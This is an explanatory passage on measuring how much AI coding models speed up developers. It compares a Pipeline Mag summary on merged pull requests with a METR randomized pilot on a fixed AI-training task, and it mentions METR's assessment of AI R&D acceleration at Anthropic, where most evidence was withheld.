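According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary, starting to use a coding agent raised the number of merged pull requests far more than switching to a better model did. The models were not randomly assigned, and a count of merged pull requests does not measure changes in their size or value.

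METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) produced a very different result. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design avoids the main problems of METR's second trial. All participants had AI, so none had a reason to refuse to take part, and all did the same task, so none could withhold the tasks that suit AI best. But the design cannot measure how much AI helps compared with working unaided. The task also had a single measurable goal, like a benchmark problem, and participants did not need a colleague's approval or have to decide what was worth doing.

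The two results are therefore compatible. A better model can nearly halve the time a well-defined task takes without increasing the work a team merges, if review is the bottleneck or programmers spend the saved time on other things. The comparisons also used different older models, since most developers who lost Fable 5 went back to Opus 4.8, which is newer than the model in METR's pilot.

AI companies have more detailed data on their own programmers and researchers, but outsiders can see little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
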